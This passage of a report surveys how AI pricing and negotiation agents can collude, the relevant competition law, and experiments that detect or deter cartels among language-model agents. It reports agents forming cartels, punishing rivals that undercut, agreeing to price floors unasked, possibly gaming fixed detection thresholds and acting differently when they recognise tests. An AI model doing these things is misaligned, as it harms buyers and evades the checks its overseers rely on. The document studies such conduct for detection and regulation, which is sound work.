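which requires *q* to be at least 0.75. A rival that considers both prices equally likely will discount. Once it has heard from the supplier's agent, it stays at $30, and 18,000 shoppers each pay $5 more than they otherwise would. In the carton market, high prices depended on the threat of a price war. Here one remark from a supplier is enough, because undercutting a retailer that stays at $30 doesn't pay.

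The Agent2Agent protocol doesn't prevent a supplier's agent from using what it learned from one customer when it bargains with the next.

A common customer can link competitors too. When the retailer's agent tells one packaging maker that another has quoted $88, the purpose is usually to get a lower offer, which is how buyers make suppliers compete. But if the agent reveals that the other maker won't go below $91 all year, the first maker has less reason to offer $88.

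Competitors can also share an intermediary. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* describes a Danish case in which Effekthandel acted for about 50 competing generators of heat and electricity and took a commission from each. Effekthandel told the generators how the arrangement enabled higher prices. A court found that this was a bid-rigging cartel, even without explicit coordination on price. All the generators have contested the finding. The first six fines ranged from about €3,900 to €40,000, and some were lower because a competition lawyer had given the generators wrong advice.

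### Software that learns from several clients

A software vendor can connect far more competitors than a supplier can. The best-known example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The rent recommended to one landlord could therefore reflect what competing landlords had just agreed with their tenants. The department also alleged that rules in the software, known as guardrails, tended to push rents above the competitive level, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings.

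The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Visma Dinero's AI assistant had potential to harm competition in multiple markets* (2026) describes an assistant in an accounting program for small firms. The assistant compared a company's figures with those of other customers and could advise the company to raise its prices. The vendor's chief executive had advertised this on LinkedIn, with the example of a Copenhagen carpenter who charged 10% less than the local average. Visma Dinero has since disabled the feature.

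The law firm Schjødt notes that the assistant used anonymised averages, but these can still raise prices. Suppose five carpenters charge $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 an hour, and software advises everyone below the average to move up to it. If the two cheapest comply, the average rises from $100 to $106. After another round it reaches $109.60, and with further rounds it approaches $120, the highest price. Real customers would leave before then, and the Danish assistant also considered other factors, such as how busy the company was. Software that also advised expensive carpenters to cut their prices would avoid the upward drift but still make prices more alike.

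A vendor of negotiation software could connect buyers in the same way. If the vendor learns from one retailer's deals that the packaging supplier will accept $83, it can tell the other retailer's agent to hold out for $83. The supplier then in effect faces a single buyer, although the two retailers never agreed to buy together.

A client may not be able to tell whether this is happening. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call model providers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when their interests influence an agent without its user's knowledge. A vendor that earns more when all its clients do well has an incentive to reduce competition between them.

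### One model behind rival companies

Rivals' agents may also act alike because they run on the same language model, even if no information passes between the companies. A packaging maker can ask its own copy of the model how a competitor would respond to a price increase and treat the answer as a forecast. In the gift-set example, a rival that was at least 75% confident in such a forecast would stay at $30 without hearing from anyone.

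It is unclear how well this would work in practice, because companies give their agents different instructions and data. In the pricing experiments, some differences between agents reduced collusion and others didn't.

A shared model also makes buyers easier to exploit. Human shoppers vary, so a sales trick that works on one may fail on another. Affonso (2026) argues in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* that an AI shopping agent repeats the same biased choice across millions of purchases, so platforms and sellers can predict and exploit it.

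### Vertical tacit collusion

Affonso describes "vertical tacit collusion" between a platform and its sellers. The platform decides the order in which an agent sees products, while the sellers write the descriptions and pay for prominence. Each side learns by trial and error what makes the agent buy, without needing to communicate with the other or know that the agent is biased. Since the two sides don't compete, neither gains by undercutting the other.

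In Affonso's simulation, the agent gives each product a score of 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price, plus bonuses for features that bias it. First place in the ranking adds 1.30, while quality and price together change the score by only about 0.15. A poor product with quality 0.30 and price 0.34 therefore scores 1.243 in first place, while the best product, with quality 0.90 and price 0.49, scores −0.012 in fourth place. With no other bonuses, the agent would choose the poor product about 3.5 times as often as the best one. The buyer's gain, measured as quality minus price, would be −0.04 from the poor product and 0.41 from the best.

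Affonso ran 100 trials of 20,000 rounds each, with one platform and six sellers that charged fixed prices:

| Who learns from experience | Consumer surplus (quality minus price) | Change from the fair market |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides learned, consumers lost more than twice the 17.4% they would have lost if the two effects had added up. When the platform ranked by quality, the better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions, so persuasive descriptions came with better products. In a separate test with fixed ranking rules, sellers' learning hurt consumers only when the platform ranked entirely by payment. The platform therefore largely determines whether sellers' tricks harm consumers.

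Reviewing the agent's choices helped only partly. Consumers still lost 15.1% when they independently overrode half of its recommendations.

The shopping agent behind these results is a formula, not a language model, and it gives a product's position several times more weight than quality and price. Affonso based that weight on tests of real shopping agents, which strongly favoured products near the top of a list. With an unbiased agent, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. Every learner in the simulation also receives recent averages of the sellers' bids and manipulation, so the two sides are less separate than the paper suggests when it says they don't observe each other's strategies.

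Affonso argues that antitrust law misses this harm because it is aimed at coordination. That is probably true of cartel law. But platforms have contracts with their sellers, and a dominant platform faces separate rules on abuse of its position. EU consumer law also requires platforms to disclose paid rankings, though this wouldn't protect a retailer whose agent buys boxes through an online marketplace, because the retailer isn't a consumer.

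### What European law treats as coordination

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. In a concerted practice, competitors knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, without necessarily reaching an agreement. This requires direct or indirect contact between them and resulting market conduct. A company may still watch its rivals' prices and adapt to them on its own.

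The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this rule to software in *Eturas* (2016). Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a shared booking system, whose administrator sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts and then built the cap into the system. The Court ruled that authorities may presume that an agency which knew of the message colluded, unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting openly or reporting the cap. Proof that the administrator sent the message was not enough by itself to show that an agency knew of it. The ruling is harder to apply to AI agents, because an AI agent may read and act on such a message before any employee sees it.

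The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how it applies Article 101 to cooperation between competitors, recognise that rivals can exchange information through a common supplier, customer, platform or algorithm. But a leak doesn't automatically make everyone in the chain liable. In two 2006 cases about toys and football shirts, the English Court of Appeal asked whether the first retailer could be taken to intend that the supplier would pass on its pricing plans, and whether the second retailer used those plans knowing how the supplier had got them. In the gift-set example, the first retailer only wanted to justify a smaller order, so the case against it would be weak. The rival that used the information and the supplier that passed it on would be at greater risk of liability.

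*AI and collusion* (2026), published in March by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), applies similar principles to AI. It warns companies not to let rivals' confidential information influence their prices, even if they never see the information themselves. In February, the CMA had begun investigating Hilton, IHG and Marriott over data they shared through STR, an analytics tool owned by CoStar. The CMA scheduled the first stage, information gathering, to last until August, according to its *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Competition, antitrust and trade* notes that opening the case did not mean the CMA had found an infringement.

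An authority can find against a hub on the basis of separate contracts alone. Mondaq's *Fixing Prices Doesn't Fix Competition* describes how a Danish consumer received ten identical offers from different garages through the platform Autobutler. The Danish authority concluded that Autobutler had made individual agreements with hundreds of repair shops that led them to charge the same prices for certain repairs.

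### Section 1 and the RealPage case

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A hub-and-spoke claim needs evidence that competitors had an understanding with each other (the "rim"), as well as evidence that they dealt with a common hub. Buying the same software doesn't prove such an understanding. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs had dropped their argument that the hotels had agreed with each other, and the court found that the separate licences did not restrain trade.

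The government based its case against RealPage on the pooled data and the design of the software. The Justice Department and several states sued the company in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. They alleged one agreement to share sensitive information and another to use software that aligned competitors' prices. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

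RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025. Its main terms separate the moment when software recommends a rent from the earlier stage when a developer trains its models:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may use the landlord's own data and public data, but generally not competitors' confidential data.
- To train its models, RealPage may use competitors' data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state.
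- Landlords must be free to reject recommendations and must set their own conditions for accepting them automatically. Limits on price increases must match those on decreases.
- A monitor oversees compliance for three years, which the government may extend by up to 18 months.

A federal judge approved the settlement on 18 May (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). The Charlotte television station WSOC-TV reports that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing and that North Carolina's own case is continuing. In September, a group of states argued that the federal deal did not resolve their claims (Monterose, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, 2026).

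Renters had sued separately. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a Tennessee court approved their settlement, according to a filing of 15 October. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the defendants deny the allegations and that the court never decided who was right.

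RealPage has therefore changed its software without a court ruling that the old version was illegal. The terms bind only RealPage, and they still allow one company's models to use public data to recommend rents to many competing landlords.

### California's rule on common pricing algorithms

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, and applies to every industry. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, a pricing algorithm is "common" if at least two parties use it and it draws on competitor data to set prices or commercial terms. If two packaging makers rent the same pricing agent and it uses competitors' prices, the agent could therefore meet this definition, but that alone doesn't break the law.

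The act prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits users and distributors of such an algorithm from coercing another person into adopting the price or commercial term it recommends. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) points out that the act doesn't define "coerce". It isn't clear, for example, whether a vendor would coerce a client by making recommendations tedious to override.

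The procedural change may matter more. Plaintiffs suing under the Cartwright Act no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by each company. They can start a case more easily, but they still have to prove the conspiracy. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) adds that it is uncertain whether the lower standard will apply in federal court.

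An earlier version of the bill, published by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, would have banned any pricing algorithm that used or was trained on nonpublic competitor data. Legislators dropped that rule. According to Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms*, the final act probably prohibits little that the Cartwright Act did not already cover, because it requires a conspiracy or coercion.

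### Should the law reach tacit collusion?

Companies whose agents keep prices high merely by watching each other generally break no law. Ghaemi's survey, *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, argues that antitrust law is inadequate for autonomous agents because it depends on human intent and explicit agreement. It lists strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent, among the possible remedies. In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning certain pricing algorithms, in particular those that reward a rival for a high price and punish it for a low one. Investigators could test for this by giving an algorithm invented prices and observing its responses, which they can't do with a human manager.

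Others think existing law can deal with most of the problem. The Justice Department obtained the RealPage settlement under a statute from 1890. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025) likewise described the bill as clarifying that a price-fixing conspiracy remains illegal when it uses a common algorithm. These examples show that old law can apply to software that connects competitors, but they give little indication of whether it can apply to two separate agents that have never exchanged a message.

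For those agents, the UK's CMA can act without proving an agreement. It can investigate a whole market and impose remedies for coordination, whether tacit or explicit, without declaring past price matching illegal. This is a weak deterrent, because a company that expects only a future remedy may keep the profits it makes until then.

Others worry that wider rules would punish ordinary competition. If the price of paper rises by $1, both packaging makers may raise their prices by $1, and a shop that matches a rival's discount is reacting to a competitor. The American lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court cannot sensibly order a company to ignore its competitors when it sets prices. Richard Posner disagreed in 1969 and wanted the Sherman Act to cover tacit collusion. But as a judge in 2015, he ruled that it did not, partly because a company could otherwise fear liability for merely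 following a rival's price increase.

Harrington's test wouldn't prohibit simple cost increases, but it wouldn't catch every agent that helps keep prices high. A ban on punishing rivals for undercutting could miss agents like Gemini in Lee's experiment, which kept prices high but seldom responded when a rival undercut it. Strict liability for high prices would catch such agents, but authorities would then have to determine the competitive price, which companies themselves rarely know. The CMA writes that researchers have reached no overall consensus on algorithmic collusion. A broad ban would be premature while most of the evidence on language models comes from simulations, but that is no reason to exempt agents that exchange promises in words.

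### When an agent makes the agreement unasked

If a packaging maker tells its agent only to maximise profit, and the agent agrees with a competitor's agent never to sell below $15, the company would probably be liable for that agreement in Europe. The Horizontal Guidelines compare an algorithm with an employee or an outside consultant who works under the firm's direction or control. Lexgo's *Agentic AI* quotes their conclusion that the algorithm "remains under the firm's control" and that the firm is therefore liable.

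The UK takes a similar position. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that companies are responsible if their agent does something illegal. That guidance covers consumer law, but the law firm Bristows says the same applies under competition law, where a company is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent.

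The comparison with an employee matters because EU law is more lenient toward companies when an outside contractor colludes. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a company is liable for an independent contractor's collusion only if it directed the contractor, knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. A company might argue that its vendor's agent resembles such a contractor, but it would struggle to claim that the risk was unforeseeable after published experiments in which agents formed cartels, especially if it gave the agent a private channel to competitors and no rule against fixing prices.

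American companies can't rely on instructions alone either. In a 1972 case, a human purchasing agent at a Hilton hotel threatened to stop buying from a supplier that refused to pay into a local business association. Hilton had told him not to take part in such a boycott, but an appeals court upheld the company's conviction under the Sherman Act.

It is less certain that courts will extend that reasoning to software. In the Amazon poster cases that Bristows describes, people made the illegal agreement and used pricing software to carry it out. The CMA fined one seller, Trod, £163,371, and an American court fined David Topkins $20,000. Criminal antitrust cases in the United States generally require intent, and if no employee knew about the agreement, prosecutors would have to show whose intent it was.

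A company that finds a collusive agreement in its agent's logs has a reason to report it quickly. UK fines can reach 10% of annual turnover, and the Competition and Markets Authority now offers leniency (a reduced penalty or none) to companies that report an exchange of sensitive information through a shared algorithm.

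## Detecting and reducing collusion between agents

Agents that collude tacitly leave no agreement in their logs. An investigator has to infer collusion from what the sellers charge and earn, or from how their agents react when one seller's agent cuts its price, and both kinds of evidence can be misleading.

### Comparing profits with a benchmark

A common collusion index places the sellers' profit between two reference values:

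index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The competitive profit is what sellers earn when each sets the price that is best for itself in a single round. The monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set all their prices. The index is 0 under full competition and 1 under full collusion. Lee's figures for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek are this index as a percentage.

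Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026) calculate it in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* for two agents that ran on a small DeepSeek-R1 model. The agents set prices for 300 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 20 times. Each unit cost $1. The competitive price was $1.473, at which each seller earned $22.30 per round, and the monopoly price was $1.925, at which each earned $33.75. Agents told to maximise profit charged $1.669 on average and earned $27.36:

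(27.36 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30) = 5.06 / 11.45 = 0.44

The researchers then told the agents to avoid collusion. The index fell to 0.19, but the average price rose to $1.90, and the sellers earned less because they lost sales. When the prompt also contained Wikipedia's definition of a cartel, the index fell to 0.01 and the price rose to $2.07, above the monopoly price. Such prompts worked better with GPT-5.4, so the small model was probably part of the problem. An investigator should still check the price as well as the index.

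An outdated cost estimate can also make the index high when there is no collusion. Suppose retailers in the carton market will pay up to $15, and the cost of a carton rises from $10 to $12 because paper has become more expensive. Competing makers now charge about $12. An investigator who still assumes a cost of $10 calculates a profit of $2 out of a possible $5, which gives an index of 0.4 when the true value is 0. An outdated estimate can hide collusion too. If the cost falls to $8 and the makers keep charging $10, the old figures give an index of 0, although the makers now keep $2 of a possible $7.

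In an experiment, researchers know the right benchmark for measuring excess profit because they wrote the demand formula. Riemer and colleagues concede that nobody knows this formula in a real market, so nobody can measure the excess profit exactly.

Some agents charge high prices because they misunderstand the market. Tran and Yu (2026) check for this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by multiplying every price in the market by ten, as if the currency had changed. Sellers that understood the market would also multiply their own prices by ten, which would leave the index unchanged. With Qwen3-8B, a price-based version of the index fell from 1.86 to 0.98. A cartel would aim to earn more than the competitive profit, but a smaller model in the same family priced so far above the monopoly level that it earned only 13% of that profit.

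### Testing for punishment

Tran and Yu look for the punishment that holds a cartel together. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories and the random numbers for the coming rounds. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price by 10% for one round, then compare the rival's next price with its price in the original market.

If both agents charge $1.81 and one cuts its price to $1.63, a rival that also drops to $1.63 has matched the full cut, which is a response of 1. A rival maximising only its current profit would also lower its price, with a response of 0.29 to 0.44 in this market. A response counts as punishment only if it is stronger than that and the cut leaves the undercutter worse off.

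The test can distinguish between markets with similar prices and profits. Tran and Yu trained one version of a small model against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. Each version then played against a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. When one agent in the first pair was forced to cut its price, its rival ignored the cut, and the undercutter gained 39% of one round's competitive profit. In the second pair, the rival matched the cut in full, and the undercutter lost 18%. Only the second pair was enforcing its high price, and only four of nine training runs of this kind produced such a pair.

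Agents can also punish price cuts without reaching high prices. GPT-5.2 matched price cuts in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, so an investigator needs evidence of both punishment and high prices.

A retailer pays the same price whether or not the sellers' agents punish undercutting, but the remedy differs. If the agents ignore undercutting, a seller that lowers its price will profit, and better instructions may be enough to make it try. If they punish undercutting, someone has to change how much a seller gains or loses by cutting its price.

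The test needs a market that an auditor can copy. For agents already in use, Tran and Yu suggest replicating the market or comparing price cuts across similar markets, both of which give less precise results. A price cut that lasts only one round can also miss agents that punish only repeated undercutting. Lee and Park (2026) conclude in *Faithful yet Collusive* that reading what agents write about their own reasoning has not been enough as the only safeguard.

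### A written ban and a system of fines

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether penalties reduce collusion better than a prohibition. They used a Cournot market, in which companies choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two companies could each make two products. Here, collusion means dividing the market so that each company leaves one product to the other.

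The researchers formed six pairs from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three with the same model on both sides and three mixed. They ran each pair 15 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, the agents' prompts banned collusion and market division. In the third, the researchers published a rulebook that listed the evidence of collusion and the penalty for each stage.

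Ordinary program code enforced the rulebook. After each round, it checked the public figures for warning signs, such as one company dominating a product or both companies changing their output together. A first violation led to a warning. Further violations led to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the code removed the company from the market for a few rounds. A company could earn relief by competing again. The agents saw their current status before every decision, and the code recorded each step in a log that allowed additions but no changes.

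| | No rules | Written ban | Rulebook with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (level 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs at level 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The written ban made almost no difference to collusion on average. With GPT-5 Mini on both sides, the collusion level rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The rulebook reduced collusion in all six pairs.

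Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a condition for deterrence: the probability of a penalty times its size must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the carton market, each maker gains $250 per round by colluding, so if the chance of a penalty is one half, the penalty has to be at least $500. But the condition uses the gain from a single round, and in the experiment the first penalty took effect around round 5 on average. A maker that colludes for five rounds gains $1,250, so the penalty would have to be at least $2,500.

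Reading the rules was not enough to stop the agents from colluding. The code intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of that drop was the fines, so it doesn't measure how much customers gained. Removing a company is an odd remedy when there are only two sellers, because it leaves the other with a monopoly.

A more basic weakness is that the collusion level depends on market concentration and specialisation, and the code penalised the agents for both. Agents that learned to avoid the penalties would score well even if they had found another way to keep prices up. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds. Such a system also needs an operator with power over both competitors. An online marketplace might have that power, but a retailer that buys boxes from two makers usually doesn't.

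### Warnings, damages and a third seller

Garra (2026) compared three measures against collusion in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices in the same kind of market as in Riemer and colleagues' experiment, with the same competitive and monopoly prices. The first measure was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market.

The second reduced the agents' profits by the damages they could expect to pay. Each round, a formula estimated the probability of detection from how far prices exceeded the competitive level. It multiplied that probability by the seller's accumulated overcharge and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. The agents didn't know the formula and saw only that high prices earned them less.

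The third measure added a seller that drew its prices at random from around the old competitive price. These are the results over the last 50 of 300 rounds, with seven runs per measure. Here the index uses prices instead of profits, so a seller can't lower it by charging too much:

| Measure | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
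| Warning | $1.582 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | $1.325 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The last row uses a different benchmark because a third seller lowers the competitive price to about $1.38. Garra calls the results exploratory because the samples are small and all the agents used the same model.

The damages formula worked well partly because it contained the true competitive price, which a real authority would have to estimate. Fines without a formula reduced collusion much less. When Riemer and colleagues had a copy of the model act as a "warden" that could fine the sellers, the profit-based index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39.

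The third seller had the largest effect, but it was not a real business. It did not pursue its own profit, so it couldn't learn to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that three ordinary agents can collude, so a retailer that invites a third packaging maker to bid may gain little if the newcomer uses the same sort of agent as the others.

Changing the sellers' ordinary instructions had nearly as large an effect as any of these measures. The prompt for the agents in the table included an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability". Another prompt included a reminder that a lower price than the competitor's usually means more sales. With that prompt and no other measure, the index was −0.17. This change would cost a company nothing, but a company that profits from high prices has little reason to make it.

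### Training on moral preferences

Training a model may have a more lasting effect than changing its prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on small sets of artificial examples from economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The examples for the "rational" version showed how to maximise its own gain, while those for the "moral" version also considered what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

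Each version then set prices against a copy of itself, with the same two prompts that Garra used. The competitive price was again $1.473 and the monopoly price $1.925:

| Model | Price with the profitability prompt | Price with the undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | $1.838 | $1.528 |
| Rational version | $1.726 | $1.475 |
| Moral version | $1.639 | $1.436 |

With the first prompt, moral training cut the average excess over the competitive price by more than half, from $0.365 to $0.166, which is still a considerable overcharge. These averages come from only three runs of 300 rounds each.

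It isn't clear why the moral version charged less. A seller that asks what would happen if both sellers acted as it does should conclude that both would earn the most by charging $1.925. That calculation leaves out customers, because the games used for training had only two players and counted only their gains. The model may have learned a broader idea of fairness than the examples contained, or the training may have changed its pricing in some unrelated way. Without knowing which, a company can't assume the effect would carry over to a different market.

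A company might also be at a disadvantage if it alone adopted the moral version. When a moral agent competed with a rational one under the first prompt, the moral agent settled on a price of about $1.68 and rarely changed it. The rational agent charged slightly less and earned more.

### Changing what competitors can see

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) looks for remedies among the measures people already use against human cartels. One option is to change the market so that sellers learn less about each other. Keppo and colleagues' test with unequal data suggests that withholding rivals' prices can help.

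The case for publishing prices later is weaker. By the condition for the carton market, two makers that discount future money by 10% a year could keep the price at $15 even if each needed seven years to notice an undercut, so a month's delay wouldn't deter them. A delay could still make it harder for the agents to settle on a common high price in the first place. Riemer and colleagues found that adding random noise made collusion slightly worse, if it had any effect, so noise is no substitute for a delay.

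Buyers and new sellers use published prices too. A retailer that can't see what boxes cost elsewhere is more likely to accept $91 when another maker would charge $88, and a company thinking of making boxes can't tell whether it would be profitable. Showing current prices only to buyers would be easy to get around, because a seller could register as a buyer. A detector like the one in *Institutional AI* also depends on the full data, so somebody has to keep receiving it.

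Keeping the information from each negotiation separate is a narrower measure. The supplier's agent would start every negotiation without access to what other customers had told it. In the gift-set example, it could not have mentioned that a large customer was skipping its November discount. The supplier still needs to plan production, but for that the agent only needs the amount of free capacity, not the reason for it.

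The retailer can likewise keep each packaging maker's quote secret from the other, and replace some of the lost bargaining pressure by asking both for sealed final offers. None of this prevents tacit collusion through prices the makers publish themselves.

### Certification before use

Riemer and colleagues want companies to prove that an agent competes before they let it make market decisions. The agent would have to pass tests in simulated markets that resemble the one it will work in. The test cases would have to stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers couldn't train a model to pass them. Until an agent has passed, regulators would presume that it colludes.

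One objection is that simulated markets are too simple to predict real ones. Riemer and colleagues answer that real markets often make coordination easier, for instance because the same competitors meet for years and demand follows the seasons. Another objection is that the law lets human managers follow a competitor's price, so a stricter rule for software would be unfair. They reply that the law tolerates tacit collusion between people because it is difficult and unstable, and that AI agents remove this difficulty.

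High profits alone don't show that agents are colluding. Riemer and colleagues treat profits above the competitive level as possible only through collusion, but Tran and Yu found high profits in pairs of agents that didn't punish undercutting. This dispute may not matter much when deciding whether to certify an agent, because a regulator that wants to protect buyers can reject an agent that overcharges for any reason. The regulator would need better evidence to accuse the agent's owner of running a cartel.

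Deciding what to certify is harder. The same model priced above or below the competitive level depending on one sentence in Garra's prompts, and Lu and colleagues' moral agent charged more against a rational opponent than against a copy of itself. Certifying the model alone would therefore be little evidence of how an agent will price. A certificate would have to cover the model, the prompt and the market data together, with tests against several kinds of competitor, and the company would need a new one whenever it changed any of these three. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Certification could screen out agents that collude readily, but it couldn't replace checks on agents already in use.

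### What one company can check

A company normally has only its own agent's records. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test that uses only the data a seller's pricing algorithm collects. The test estimates the seller's regret, meaning how much more it could have earned by charging other prices. In the carton market, a maker that matches its competitor at $15 has a regret of $249 per round, because it would have earned that much more by charging $14.99. If regret stays that high round after round, the agent is passing up easy profit, as it would in a cartel. Near the competitive price, regret is close to zero.

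To calculate regret, the company has to know roughly what it would have sold at other prices, so its agent must sometimes try them. The original test required an algorithm that gave every possible price some chance of being chosen. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) relaxes this requirement by assuming the highest regret that fits the data.

An outside auditor also has to trust the company's cost figures. If the packaging maker claims that a carton costs $14.90 instead of $10, it appears to earn $5 in total at a price of $15 and $9 at $14.99, so its calculated regret falls from $249 to $4. A company that audits its own agent has no reason to falsify these figures and knows its costs better than any authority.

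The company can also adapt Tran and Yu's test by running it on copies of its own agent, even if it can't copy the market. It gives one copy the real price history and the other the same history with a competitor's price cut added. If the second copy lowers its price by much more than current profit would justify, or keeps it low after the competitor has returned to the old price, the agent may be helping to enforce a high price. The company still won't know how the competitor's agent would respond if the company cut its price.

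A retailer that only buys boxes has less evidence, because it sees the makers' quotes but not their costs or sales. It can check whether quotes fall when paper gets cheaper as well as rise when paper gets more expensive. Quotes that stay high are a reason to look further, but the makers may have bought their paper months earlier at the old price. The retailer can also ask a maker from another region to bid. If that maker offers $88, the retailer can buy at that price, though the bid doesn't prove that its usual suppliers colluded.

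## Deals that suit both companies and wrong other people

Two companies' agents can bargain honestly, stay within their mandates and break no competition rule, and still agree on terms that harm somebody else. Suppose the packaging maker's agent lets the retailer change the size of each delivery until the day before production. The retailer can keep less spare stock and pays a slightly higher price in return. The packaging maker copes by telling its workers one day ahead whether they have a shift. Nobody consulted the workers, who can't plan childcare or a second job and don't know what they will earn that week.

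### How the harm drops out of the calculation

An agent pursues the goals in its mandate, and people outside the mandate matter only if they cost its principal money. In the packaging order, delivery a week earlier saves the retailer $2 per unit and costs the supplier $1 in overtime, so both agents have a reason to agree to it. Suppose the late shifts also cost the workers the equivalent of $1.50 per unit in lost sleep and missed evenings, even after their overtime pay. Earlier delivery then loses $0.50 per unit overall, but the agents will still choose it because neither utility function includes the workers' loss, which economists call an externality.

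Skilled bargaining can make this worse. A concession is especially cheap for the supplier when somebody else bears the cost, so agents that are good at logrolling will tend to find such concessions. If the supplier had to pay its workers the extra $1.50, earlier delivery would cost it $2.50, which is more than the retailer gains, and the agents would leave it out of the deal.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a related problem among human employees. An employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. If attention to one task leaves less for the others, a bonus on the measured task draws the employee away from the unmeasured ones. Suppose a human buyer divides ten hours a week between bargaining over prices and checking working conditions, and the retailer's benefit is the hours on the first multiplied by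 the hours on the second. With five hours on each, the benefit is 25. A bonus for savings might shift the split to nine hours and one, which cuts the benefit to 9. If the buyer spends all ten hours on price, the benefit is zero. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when the employer gets no benefit unless the unmeasured task is done, and the employee will do some work without a bonus, the best contract can be a flat salary with no bonus.

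Software doesn't get tired or work for a bonus, so the model applies to AI agents only by analogy. In a negotiation, the seller can concede only so much, so a lower price can mean worse terms elsewhere, and an agent judged on price has no reason to protect a term that its score leaves out. The equivalent of a flat salary would be a mandate to buy at $90 or less, with no credit for a price below that. The retailer would then also give up savings that hurt nobody, which is a reason to look for more precise limits.

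### Price and dignity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant contrasted what has a price with what has dignity. Something with a price has an equivalent that can replace it. In a passage that McManus quotes in *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity*, Kant writes that things that meet general human needs have a market price, and things that suit a taste have a "fancy price". A cardboard box has a market price, and a collector's gift tin has a fancy price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant famously claimed that humans have no price, only a distinctive and incomparable worth.

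This doesn't rule out paying people to work. A wage is the price of labour. Kant objected to treating people merely as means, and the workers who make boxes for the retailer also earn wages for their own purposes. In the example, however, the two companies trade the workers' free time as if it were spare factory capacity.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are easier for a purchasing department to apply. Under them, companies should respect internationally recognised human rights, including those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as the rights to reasonable limits on working hours and to pay that secures "an existence worthy of human dignity". Companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm through their own activities. They should also try to prevent harm directly linked to their products through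 a business relationship, even if they did not contribute to it.

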